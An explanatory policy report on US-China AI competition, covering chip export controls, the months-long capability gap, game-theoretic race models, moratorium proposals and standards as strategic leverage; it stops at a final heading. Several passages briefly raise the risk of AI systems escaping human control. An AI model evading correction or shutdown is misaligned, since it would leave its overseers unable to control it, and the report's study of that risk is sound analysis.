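# Can shared safety and ethics norms manage the US-China competition over AI?

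## The competition, and what a shared norm would have to achieve

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Their governments and companies compete to build the most capable systems, secure the chips those systems run on, put AI to military use and win customers in other countries. Both governments also say that some uses and failures of AI would endanger them both, whoever is ahead. This has led to proposals for common rules on safety and ethics, like those the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on for nuclear and biological weapons while they remained rivals. Whether such rules could manage the competition depends a good deal on how close it is and on what counts as success.

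### What the two countries compete over

The contest over models gets the most attention. Some strategists believe that the first country to build AI far more capable than people, usually called superintelligence, could dominate all the others. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build it first, and President Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote both and say the idea of a race has taken hold in the United States. They judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, American talk of a race could help start one.

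Military use is harder to observe. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to speed up the automation of warfare and give leaders less time to decide in a crisis. They add that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", so the two sides may disagree about who is stronger, and each may enter a confrontation expecting to win.

The United States and China also compete for customers abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export office, describes the United States as committed to "the global adoption of American technology". Chinese developers compete mostly by letting anyone download their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for free. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), a Council on Foreign Relations interview, the council's senior fellow Chris McGuire points out that a model that is free to download can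 still be expensive to use. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is too large for an ordinary computer and has to run on advanced cloud chips, almost all of them from American firms. Moonshot itself charged more for access than American companies charged for some versions of their flagship models.

### How close they are

The most recent count puts the gap at about three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched the score of the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. As of December 3, 2026, that was 93 days, and the closed model was Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic. The count was 64 days on November 4, when Moonshot published the weights, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. It covers only public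 models, and the American companies may have reached the same score earlier with unreleased ones.

The gap between American and Chinese models is larger when averaged over a longer period. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, on which every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. For 2026, Epoch AI also compared open models with closed ones, a rough proxy for comparing the two countries, and found that open models lagged by an average of four months.

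The gap is wider in hacking. In July 2026, the US and British governments' AI testing bodies published a joint study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). McGuire cites the assessment as putting the lag at about six months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found nearly the same lag for a different Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

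Other reports suggest that the gap has nearly vanished. Business Today (2026) quoted Stanford University's annual AI Index as finding that it had "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7% in March 2026. In October the Chinese state newspaper China Daily put the difference at around 3% and called it the lowest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). The March figure is lower still, so the two presumably rest on different comparisons. Most of the disagreement over the gap comes from the units, because a few per cent on a test can amount to a whole generation of models. In Raschka's data the best Chinese model scored 337 and the best American one 368, a difference of 8%, or three months.

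This evidence suggests that China's lag in late 2026 is three to seven months, with hacking at the upper end. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that the lag could widen to as much as nine months, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Distillation here means sending hundreds of thousands or millions of queries to a rival's model and training one's own on the answers.

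*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that, for anyone who wants the two countries to slow down, the gap that matters is the one that would exist if the Americans slowed, rather than the present one. It divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part, based on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through means such as smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. The homegrown part would keep growing during an American pause, while the derived part would have less to draw on. Nobody has a good measure of how large each part is, though the White House has said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data taken illicitly from American laboratories.

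### Chip export controls

Export controls are government limits on selling or renting out technology abroad. The United States introduced the ones that matter most here in October 2022. They cover the processors that train and run large models, especially those from the American company Nvidia. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, they are meant to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can get for frontier models, both military and civilian.

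Washington has tightened the controls over the years, with one large exception. On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip though not its best, to approved Chinese customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026). BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made the change formal in January. Officials, who had previously presumed that they would refuse a licence for such a chip, now judged each application separately. Buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the product. BIS said in its official announcement (2026) that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

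Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, then announced on November 17 that it had stopped shipping them, as reported in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The company gave no reason. By then Beijing had restricted imports of the H200 to reduce its dependence on American technology, and some 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval.

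That same week Washington closed a gap in the other direction. The controls had covered shipments of chips, so a Chinese company could get round them by renting time on American chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre. A rule of November 2026 is meant to stop this, according to BIS (2026), whose statement uses "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's official term for AI since September. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out how the rule works. Anyone who supplies advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. Significant means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H200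 rates a little under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 such chips, a small number for a data centre that trains large models. Operators who already serve Chinese companies above that threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, from which Washington thinks chips are likely to be diverted.

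Washington imposes the controls and Beijing works around them, so they are not a shared norm. But they affect any attempt to agree on one, because Washington could offer to relax them, and because Beijing has reason to wonder whether the next American safety proposal is another way to hold China back.

### Norms, standards and other terms

A norm is a shared expectation of how states or developers should behave, whether or not it is legally binding. One example is the expectation that a human, not a machine, decides whether to launch a nuclear weapon. A standard is a written specification or test for checking a product, system or process, such as a fixed set of dangerous requests that a model must refuse before its developer releases it. A treaty is binding under international law on the states that join it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for example, prohibits its members from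 developing or stockpiling germ weapons. A confidence-building measure is a modest step, such as a hotline or advance notice of a missile test, that reduces misunderstanding without limiting what either side can do.

In a security dilemma, one state's steps to protect itself make another feel less safe and respond in kind. The chip controls are a fair example. Washington withholds chips because it fears what China might do with them. Beijing feels exposed and steers its companies away from American hardware, which leaves Washington with less to withhold.

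Norms for AI come in two broad kinds. Safety norms aim to prevent accidents, misuse (by terrorists or criminals, for instance) and loss of control, meaning AI systems that people can no longer correct or stop. Ethics norms concern rights, surveillance and the conduct of war. The two governments agree more on safety, because an engineered plague or a runaway system would hurt both of them. The line they agreed on in September 2026 for telling each other about serious AI incidents rests on that common interest. But the Washington think tank Brookings treats AI-enabled surveillance as a tool China uses to strengthen an illiberal model of government at home and abroad, and it lists norms and standards among the four fields in which the United States should increase its advantage. On that view, ethics norms are part of what the two countries are competing over, so they can hardly also manage the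 competition.

Military AI raises both safety and ethical problems. A weapon that fires at the wrong target by mistake is a safety problem, while one that identifies and kills the right person without a human decision is an ethical problem, however well it works.

### What "managed" can mean

People who say that norms could manage the competition may have any of four things in mind, and the four differ greatly in difficulty.

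The least demanding goal is to avoid an accidental war, which does not require either side to build less AI or build it more slowly. The two countries need ways to explain a strange event before the other side reacts to it, and perhaps an understanding about which decisions to leave to people. Hotlines and notices can meet much of this need.

Keeping a minimum level of safety requires more. The race goes on, but every developer takes at least basic precautions, such as testing for dangerous abilities and guarding its model against theft. This directly addresses the "race to the bottom on safety practices" that Rendall and colleagues warn of. These precautions take time and money, though, and each side must believe that the other is taking them too.

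Slowing the pace of development is even harder, and the size of the gap matters most here. A leader that is three months ahead and pauses alone for six may lose its lead, while a joint pause would keep the other country behind. Each therefore has a reason to refuse, and each would want far better proof of the other's conduct than a hotline requires.

The last meaning is to end the rivalry. No rule about AI safety could do that, since the two countries would still compete over markets, Taiwan and military power. Rendall and colleagues name three dangers in a race: that a rival overtakes you, that the race sets off a war, and that humanity loses control of the technology. Safety norms address the second and third. The first drives governments to race, and a safety norm leaves it more or less unchanged. It therefore seems fairer to judge norms by the first three meanings and to say each time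 which one is meant.

### Four questions for every case

Past agreements between rivals cover such different subjects and periods that they are hard to compare directly, but the same four questions apply to all of them.

1. Did each side gain more by keeping the rule than by breaking it?
2. Could each see what the other did?
3. Did behaviour change compared with what was likely anyway?
4. Did the rivalry slow, move elsewhere or speed up?

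The first condition has to hold for each side separately. A rule may suit the leader, who has the most to lose from a disaster, while the other side sees it as a way to preserve the leader's advantage. The gains from a rule also change over time. A state may keep a rule for ten years, then drop it when a breakthrough makes cheating worthwhile.

The second concerns verification, or how one party checks that another is keeping a commitment. Even chips, which are physical objects with serial numbers, have proved hard to track. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 into Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and the case was still open in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). A model's weights are stored as a computer file, and copying it leaves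 much less evidence.

Answering the third question means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the rule. Nobody observes the latter, so any answer is partly guesswork, and it is easy to get wrong. When licensed H200 shipments to China stopped in November 2026, the US policy allowing the sales had been in place since January, and Beijing had been holding up imports. Someone who knew only that the shipments had stopped would probably guess that Washington had forbidden them. Similarly, a state that keeps a promise never to build some weapon may never have had a use for it.

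The fourth concerns the competition around the rule. When a rule blocks one activity, rivals often move the same money and talent into another that the rule does not cover, which is called substitution. Chip controls are a clear example, even though only one side had agreed to them. They stopped shipments of certain processors, and Chinese companies rented the same processors abroad. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, called such rentals "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions when he introduced a bill to cover them in 2025. A regulation covering the rentals came into force on November 19, 2026, four years after the first controls.

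## How racing reduces safety, and how a norm could change that

A country deciding whether to keep a safety rule has to weigh how much the rule would slow it down and how bad it would be to come second. Race dynamics are the pressure on each competitor to give up precautions because rivals may get ahead. Researchers have tried to explain how this pressure works using small mathematical models, many of which build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

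### The basic model

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, represents its talent, money and other resources, and is drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

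A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its system works, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The variable e is enmity, meaning how bad each team considers a rival's success. At e = 0, a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. If μ is 10, it helps only a tenth as much.

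Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. The calculations are easiest with two teams and μ = 1.

Suppose that neither team knows even its own capability. Both choose the same safety level s, and each wins half the time. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny ε, its chance of winning rises by ε. Winning is worth s − (1 − e)s = es more than losing, where e is enmity, so the higher chance of winning raises the team's expected payoff by εes. The cut also adds ε of risk in the half of cases the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain equals the loss when s = 1/(2e). At enmity 1, both teams choose a safety of 1/2, and the risk of disaster is 1/2. At enmity 0.5, both choose complete safety.

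Now suppose that each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rival's. It wins if the rival is weaker, which has probability x, so a cut of ε costs it εx. The gain is larger than before. Stronger teams spend part of their advantage on safety, so scores lie closer together than capabilities do, and a small cut overtakes more rivals. The gain comes to ε(1 + e)s, which balances the cost at s = x/(1 + e). Strong teams are therefore careful and weak ones reckless. The stronger team wins, and the better of two random capabilities has density 2x, so the risk of disaster is

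∫₀¹ [1 − x/(1 + e)] · 2x dx = 1 − 2/[3(1 + e)].

This is 2/3 at enmity 1 and 5/9 at enmity 0.5.

If both capabilities are public, only the gap between them, Δ, matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the laggard has to drop to just below s − Δ. It would then get about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it let the leader win. Overtaking pays if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader chooses exactly Δ/e, or complete safety if the gap is larger than e. The gap between two random capabilities has density 2(1 − Δ), and the risk is

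∫₀ᵉ (1 − Δ/e) · 2(1 − Δ) dΔ = e − e²/3,

which gives 2/3 at enmity 1 and 5/12 at enmity 0.5.

| What the teams know | Disaster risk at enmity 1 | Disaster risk at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 0 |
| Their own capability | 2/3 | 5/9 |
| Both capabilities | 2/3 | 5/12 |

These figures show that a race can be very dangerous even if every team understands the risk perfectly. They are not forecasts, since nobody can measure safety and capability in the same units. Adding teams usually increases the danger. With five teams at enmity 1, the three risks rise to 4/5, 5/6 and 5/6. The number of teams matters here because several American companies are also racing one another, and an agreement with China would not end that race.

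*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence from real people, who played a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster. Those who were behind were more likely to choose it, and players also reacted to what their opponent had just done. The participants were not governments, but the weaker team also takes more risk in the model, at least when capabilities are private.

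### Three ways for a norm to help

A norm could reduce enmity by making it less bad to lose the race, even if the two countries still disliked each other. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, study a pledge by AI companies to give away a share of any enormous profits, which would leave the winner with less. If every company pledges half of those profits and values a donated dollar at 60% of one it keeps, enmity falls from 1 to 0.625, and the risk in the two-team race with public capabilities falls from 67% to 49%. The pledge takes effect only once every competitor has signed, and companies have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous. However, a winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. Two governments could make a similar promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, but no court could hold them to it.

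A norm could also set a minimum safety level s, if someone enforced it. In the earlier case with public capabilities and enmity 1, a minimum of 0.5 would mean that the leader no longer had to worry about a laggard with no precautions. The leader could then raise its safety to 0.5 plus the gap, and the risk would fall from 67% to 21%. But a minimum has no effect if both sides already meet it, as they do with a minimum of 0.5 when neither knows its own capability.

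Finally, the risks would fall if skimping on safety gained a team less speed. If precautions slowed everyone half as much, the effect would be the same as doubling μ. At enmity 1, the three risks would fall from 1/2 to 0, from 2/3 to 1/3, and from 2/3 to 5/12. Armstrong and colleagues think that the technology largely determines how much speed skimping gains, and that the best anyone can do is steer research towards approaches in which recklessness brings little advantage. Quicker safety tests should also help.

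### Knowing capabilities and knowing compliance

In the table, teams are safest when they know the least. This complicates a safety agreement, because verifying it requires openness, and openness may reveal that the race is close.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the original model, in which the higher score always wins. It calls a race decisive if a small lead makes victory much more likely. It finds that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In other races, public knowledge is safer because a country that can see it is far behind has little reason to take risks.

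They illustrate both effects with examples from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and Washington rushed to build long-range missiles. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 of them and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Better information might have prevented much of this buildup. In the case of the Soviet satellite Sputnik, information sped up the race instead. Sputnik was public proof that the race was close, and President Eisenhower, who had not been treating the American satellite programme as urgent, began to hurry it.

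AI in 2026 is a mixture of the two. Anyone can test the models that companies release, and the gap between the countries is a matter of months, but the companies' unreleased models are secret. People who expect AI to speed up AI research tend to think that even a small lead could settle the contest. If they are right, publishing more about who is ahead could be risky.

The information in all these models is about capability, but an agreement on minimum safety needs evidence about s, the level of safety. Proof that a rival runs the agreed tests makes the minimum credible, and it need not reveal who is winning. An inspector could report that a model passed and keep the score confidential. Evidence about safety is hard to separate completely from evidence about capability, though, because a test for dangerous abilities also measures capability. This is part of the transparency-security trade-off,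 in which inspection good enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that a rival can exploit.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

Many people who think a race is inevitable see it as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would be better off if neither did. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma instead. Each side would prefer to hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears that the other will. Their example has these payoffs for each state:

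| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If a state believes its rival will hold back with probability p, it expects a payoff of 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so it should hold back if p is more than 1/9. Even quite poor verification could then give it enough confidence to hold back. If racing against a rival that holds back were worth 12 instead of 2, racing would be better at every value of p, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. If instead mutual restraint were worth only 3 and the other payoffs kept their original values, p would have to exceed 1/2.

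Most of the disagreement is therefore about how much winning alone is worth. Advocates of racing value it highly because they think superiority makes a country secure. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticizes this view, traces it to the political scientist A.F.K. Organski, who held that a dominant power has no need to fight and that a weaker one would be foolish to try.

Katzke and Futerman put the number low, arguing from their opponents' premise that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. If so, they argue, a rival might attack before the project was finished. Losing control of such a system would also threaten the country that built it. And the few people in charge of it would have so much power that American democracy might not survive even if the US won the race.

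The danger of attack is probably the weakest of these arguments. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over a seemingly harmless activity, though they think this could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which racing is rational. In their example, Washington believes there is a 10% chance that it will lose control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. Restraint would make sense only if Washington put the chance that China will go ahead below 10%, so in this case it would need fairly good evidence that China will hold back.

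### When a moratorium would pay

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates when self-interest alone would lead states to stop racing. In its model, each of two states can either pause, which is completely safe, or race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Armstrong and colleagues had assumed that a disaster would be at most as bad as losing to a hated rival. Roussel and colleagues allow it to be far worse, and use C for its harm as a multiple of the value of a safe win.

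The formulas in the paper's appendix give two thresholds for C when two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all race and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Below about 1.6, both states race. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if the other does, as in a trust dilemma. Above about 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. If the loser would still get 30% of what the winner gets, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty about the technology also lowers them.

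Someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone would put C far above 8.9, while a government that is thinking of something like a bad industrial accident might put it below 1.6.

If one side is ahead, then for some values of C it pauses, because it is likely to win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the other side races because it sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Subversion, and American opponents of a pause expect something close to it from China.

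Roussel and colleagues think that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because fear of losing control is growing. They cite open letters by researchers, American opinion polls, the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI safety and the safety institutes that several governments have set up. Most of this evidence is Western, but the argument depends most on Beijing's estimate of C. Even in Washington, the trend has not been consistent. According to Rendall and colleagues, the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive in early 2025 targeted most federal employees working on AI for dismissal, including those working on AI safety.

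The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker, but a president facing an election may want a success before the vote. It ends when one country wins, although the loser may still build its own superintelligence, with its own risk of catastrophe.

### When better safety leads to more risk

A norm that makes AI safer may not reduce the overall danger, because rivals may respond by using more powerful versions. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models rivals that can either use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. Suppose that the most powerful version of a weapon has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, so both countries use a weaker version with a 5% chance. Researchers then reduce the powerful version's risk to 15%, and both countries switch to it. Each use is now three times as likely to cause a disaster as before, even though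 the research succeeded. Economists call this risk compensation. It happens only if the rivals were avoiding the riskiest version to begin with, since otherwise the research reduces the risk for everyone.

Shared safety research could make military AI reliable enough that countries deploy it, even though it still can't be trusted. This is a reason to combine the research with limits on use.

The same paper disagrees with Armstrong and colleagues, who find that a smaller gap always means more danger when capabilities are public. It finds that a laggard far behind waits, while one that is fairly capable and very hostile cuts corners on safety because that is its only chance of winning. If it catches up, it can be more careful, and the shared risk falls. China, a few months behind, looks more like the capable laggard than the one far behind. On this reasoning, export controls that keep China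 just behind could be more dangerous than either a much larger gap or no gap.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) suggests a bargain for such cases. The laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact is self-enforcing as long as both sides gain more from it than from racing.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

All these models start with a race, but some researchers doubt that there is one. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", and they largely agree. They see no secrecy like that of the nuclear arms race and, at least in public, no Chinese behaviour that suggests an attempt to reach superintelligence first. They add that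 much of the lobbying comes from American technology companies, which have an interest in exaggerating the threat.

Others take the race for granted. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) opens with the expectation that the race between the leading AI powers will intensify. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, notes that Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that China had a clear path to "putting up a very serious fight".

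These claims are more compatible than they sound. Aschenbrenner described what China could do "if and when" its Communist Party mobilised for the race, which implies that it had not yet done so. Alibaba's plan shows that a large Chinese company wants to build superintelligence, but reveals little about whether Beijing has made that a national goal. Public evidence shows a close commercial race over AI models and no clear sign of a Chinese state programme to reach superintelligence first, though a secret programme would leave less evidence.

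Belief in a race could start one, and the atomic bomb is a precedent. The United States built it partly out of fear that Germany would do so first. Albert Einstein, who had warned President Roosevelt about a German bomb, later said he would have done nothing had he known the Germans would fail.

### The 2026 calls to slow down

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

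Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. The call was a change of emphasis for Amodei, who in 2024 had wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

Amodei gave details in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Leading companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and let evaluators into their labs. The government could block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before it let a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. In the race model, his proposed rules would set an enforced minimum s, which inspectors would check.

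Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". The term means that companies shape regulation to suit themselves. Expensive requirements can protect large companies from small ones. But a rule can benefit Anthropic and still reduce the risk of a disaster, so the objection does not settle whether the plan is good.

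The objection that a delay would help China is harder to answer. Rendall and colleagues list the Trump administration among the critics of AI regulation who warn of losing ground to competitors. Responding to an earlier proposal to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe, the American Enterprise Institute argued that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". A wait of 60 to 90 days is nearly as long as the American lead, which Raschka put at 93 days in early December.

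In the race model, a safety rule that binds only the leader can reduce the risk of disaster but make the leader lose. Suppose that capabilities are public, enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.1. With no rules, the leader wins with a safety level of 0.1, and the risk of disaster is 90%. If a law holds the leader alone to a safety level of at least 0.5, the laggard can win with just under 0.4, and the risk falls to about 60%.

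Amodei's plan would probably set the United States back less than that. Companies could keep working during the wait, as long as the much stronger model did not help build its successor. Chinese developers who learn from American models would also have less to learn from in the meantime.

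## Safety and ethics standards as a source of strategic advantage

Many American strategists think the race model, in which every precaution slows a team down, leaves out much of what the two countries compete over. Armies need weapons that work, and buyers abroad may prefer suppliers they trust. If these strategists are right, a country could adopt strict standards out of self-interest, without proof that its rival was doing the same. But if a standard gives one side an edge, the other has reason to refuse it.

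### Reliable weapons

The military version of the argument comes mainly from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018 and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired. NSCAI's *Interim Report* (2019) found that security officials and AI ethicists largely shared the goal of safe, robust and reliable systems. Breaking Defense (2019), a defence news site, quoted the report's claim that "ethics and strategic necessity are compatible with one another".

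In NSCAI's final report, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* argues that if AI systems often fail, or behave unpredictably in ways that do serious harm, commanders will not adopt them, soldiers will not use them and Congress will not pay for them. It describes the systems of the time as brittle in unfamiliar conditions and vulnerable to attack. People also trust machines too much in some situations and too little in others. NSCAI wanted new testing methods because those that worked for older equipment could not show how AI would behave around people and other machines. It took the phrase "justified confidence" from an international engineering standard, which holds that the more someone depends on a system, the stronger the grounds for confidence should be.

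Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, warn that governments may be moving towards looser safety standards. During the Cold War, the first risk analyses for nuclear systems set thresholds for how much risk society would accept, and engineers still judge defence systems against them. There are no agreed equivalents for AI. Khlaaf and West argue that looser thresholds would weaken national security, even though their supporters cite national security as the reason for them.

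In the race model, this claim means that some precautions raise a team's score. An army that uses a slightly weaker AI system everywhere may beat one whose better system stays in the laboratory because no commander trusts it. This is plausible until users trust the system enough to use it. After that, more testing lowers the score again, and an army that is losing a war may require very little testing.

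### Trusted products

*Shaping the Terrain of AI Competition* (Hwang, 2020) starts from the worry that AI favours authoritarian states. They can collect data more easily and introduce new systems without public consent, and they have a strong motive to pay for technology that keeps them in power. The Chinese company SenseTime, for example, got face data and a place to test its products by working with the government, while American cities were banning facial recognition.

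Hwang proposes changing the technology through research that companies neglect. Some of this research would reduce AI's need for data. AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, first learned from 30 million human moves, while its successor AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. Other research would make AI more acceptable to a democratic public by making its decisions easier to explain, protecting privacy and reducing bias. Amazon, for example, found that a model it had built to sort job applications marked down résumés containing the word "women's".

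The worry about data looks much less convincing now, because American companies have led anyway and trained their models largely on text available to both countries. The point about consent is still more persuasive, since a public that rejects a technology can keep it out of hospitals and police stations.

Foreign customers may also care about trust. *Succeeding in the AI Competition with China* (Brandt, Kreps and colleagues, 2022), a Brookings strategy paper, proposes voluntary standards for certifying AI companies that support democratic values, starting with products that could be repurposed for surveillance. NSCAI's *A Favorable International Technology Order* says the United States and its allies should offer competitive alternatives to Chinese digital infrastructure.

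A certificate helps sell an AI product only if the buyer values what it certifies. Some governments want AI for surveillance, and others mainly want a low price. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, thinks cheap authoritarian AI may well outsell American products that are only slightly better and do little to promote American values.

### Writing the standard first

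A company whose patented technology becomes part of a standard can charge everyone who uses it. Axios' *The global race between China and U.S. to set the rules* gives the example of Qualcomm, an American company that profits from its wireless patents. Even if nobody owns a patent, rivals whose products do not fit the standard have to redesign them. The article also quotes a 2018 report by Chinese officials, companies and academics, which called AI standards key to "seizing a new round of technology dominance".

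China has worked hard to gain an advantage through standards. It pays companies that propose them and presses Chinese firms to vote as a bloc in standards bodies, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The Council on Competitiveness' *Win the Global Technology Competition* describes how Chinese companies also bypass those bodies by building infrastructure abroad to Chinese standards, which makes it hard for Western companies to compete there. China has also used standards development as a threat. In the mid-2000s, it did so to negotiate lower royalties on DVD technology, whose development American, European and Japanese companies had led, according to Encode, an AI policy group.

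It is less clear how much of this carries over to AI safety. A test for dangerous abilities is a procedure and may involve no patents to license. The gain would come from definitions. If the agreed meaning of "transparency" or "fairness" matches what American companies already do, Chinese companies bear the cost of adapting. Brandt and colleagues expect standards for explainability, robustness and fail-safe design to both reduce risk and make the United States more competitive.

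The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan treats influence over standards as a result of market leadership rather than a cause of it: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards." American Global Strategies' *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* quotes this passage with approval. On this view, drafting standards carefully will not help a country that is losing customers.

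### Holding allies together

NSCAI said that China's technology exports threaten, among other things, the cohesion of democratic allies. It wanted an Emerging Technology Coalition, whose members would agree on standards, research, export controls and privacy. It also had a military reason, since allies with incompatible digital systems find it harder to fight together, and Chinese-built networks in a host country could endanger American forces based there. Brandt and colleagues would work through existing groups, such as the G7 and the Quad (the United States, Australia, India and Japan).

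Common values can hold a coalition together only while its members agree on them, and by early 2025 AI safety standards had become a source of dispute between the United States and its European allies. The European Union passed a comprehensive AI law in 2024. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance told the other governments that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry".

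### Raising a rival's costs

Drexel thinks the advantage will go to "whichever power crafts and brands politically feasible international controls". Drexel's precedent is President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which offered other countries help with civilian nuclear technology. The offer made the United States look responsible, and the Soviet Union then had to spend heavily on building reactors abroad to keep up. Drexel also argues that later limits on the number of nuclear weapons made it cheaper for the United States to seek an advantage in their quality.

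Hwang proposes research to make surveillance systems easier to fool. This would make the systems less valuable to authoritarian governments, which might then invest less in AI generally.

Three experts from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, make a similar argument about military AI in *To Compete with China on Military AI, U.S. Should Set the Standards* (Breaking Defense, 2025). They want the United States to lead in setting norms for it, which they say also means working with Beijing.

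### What happens to the edge if both adopt the rule

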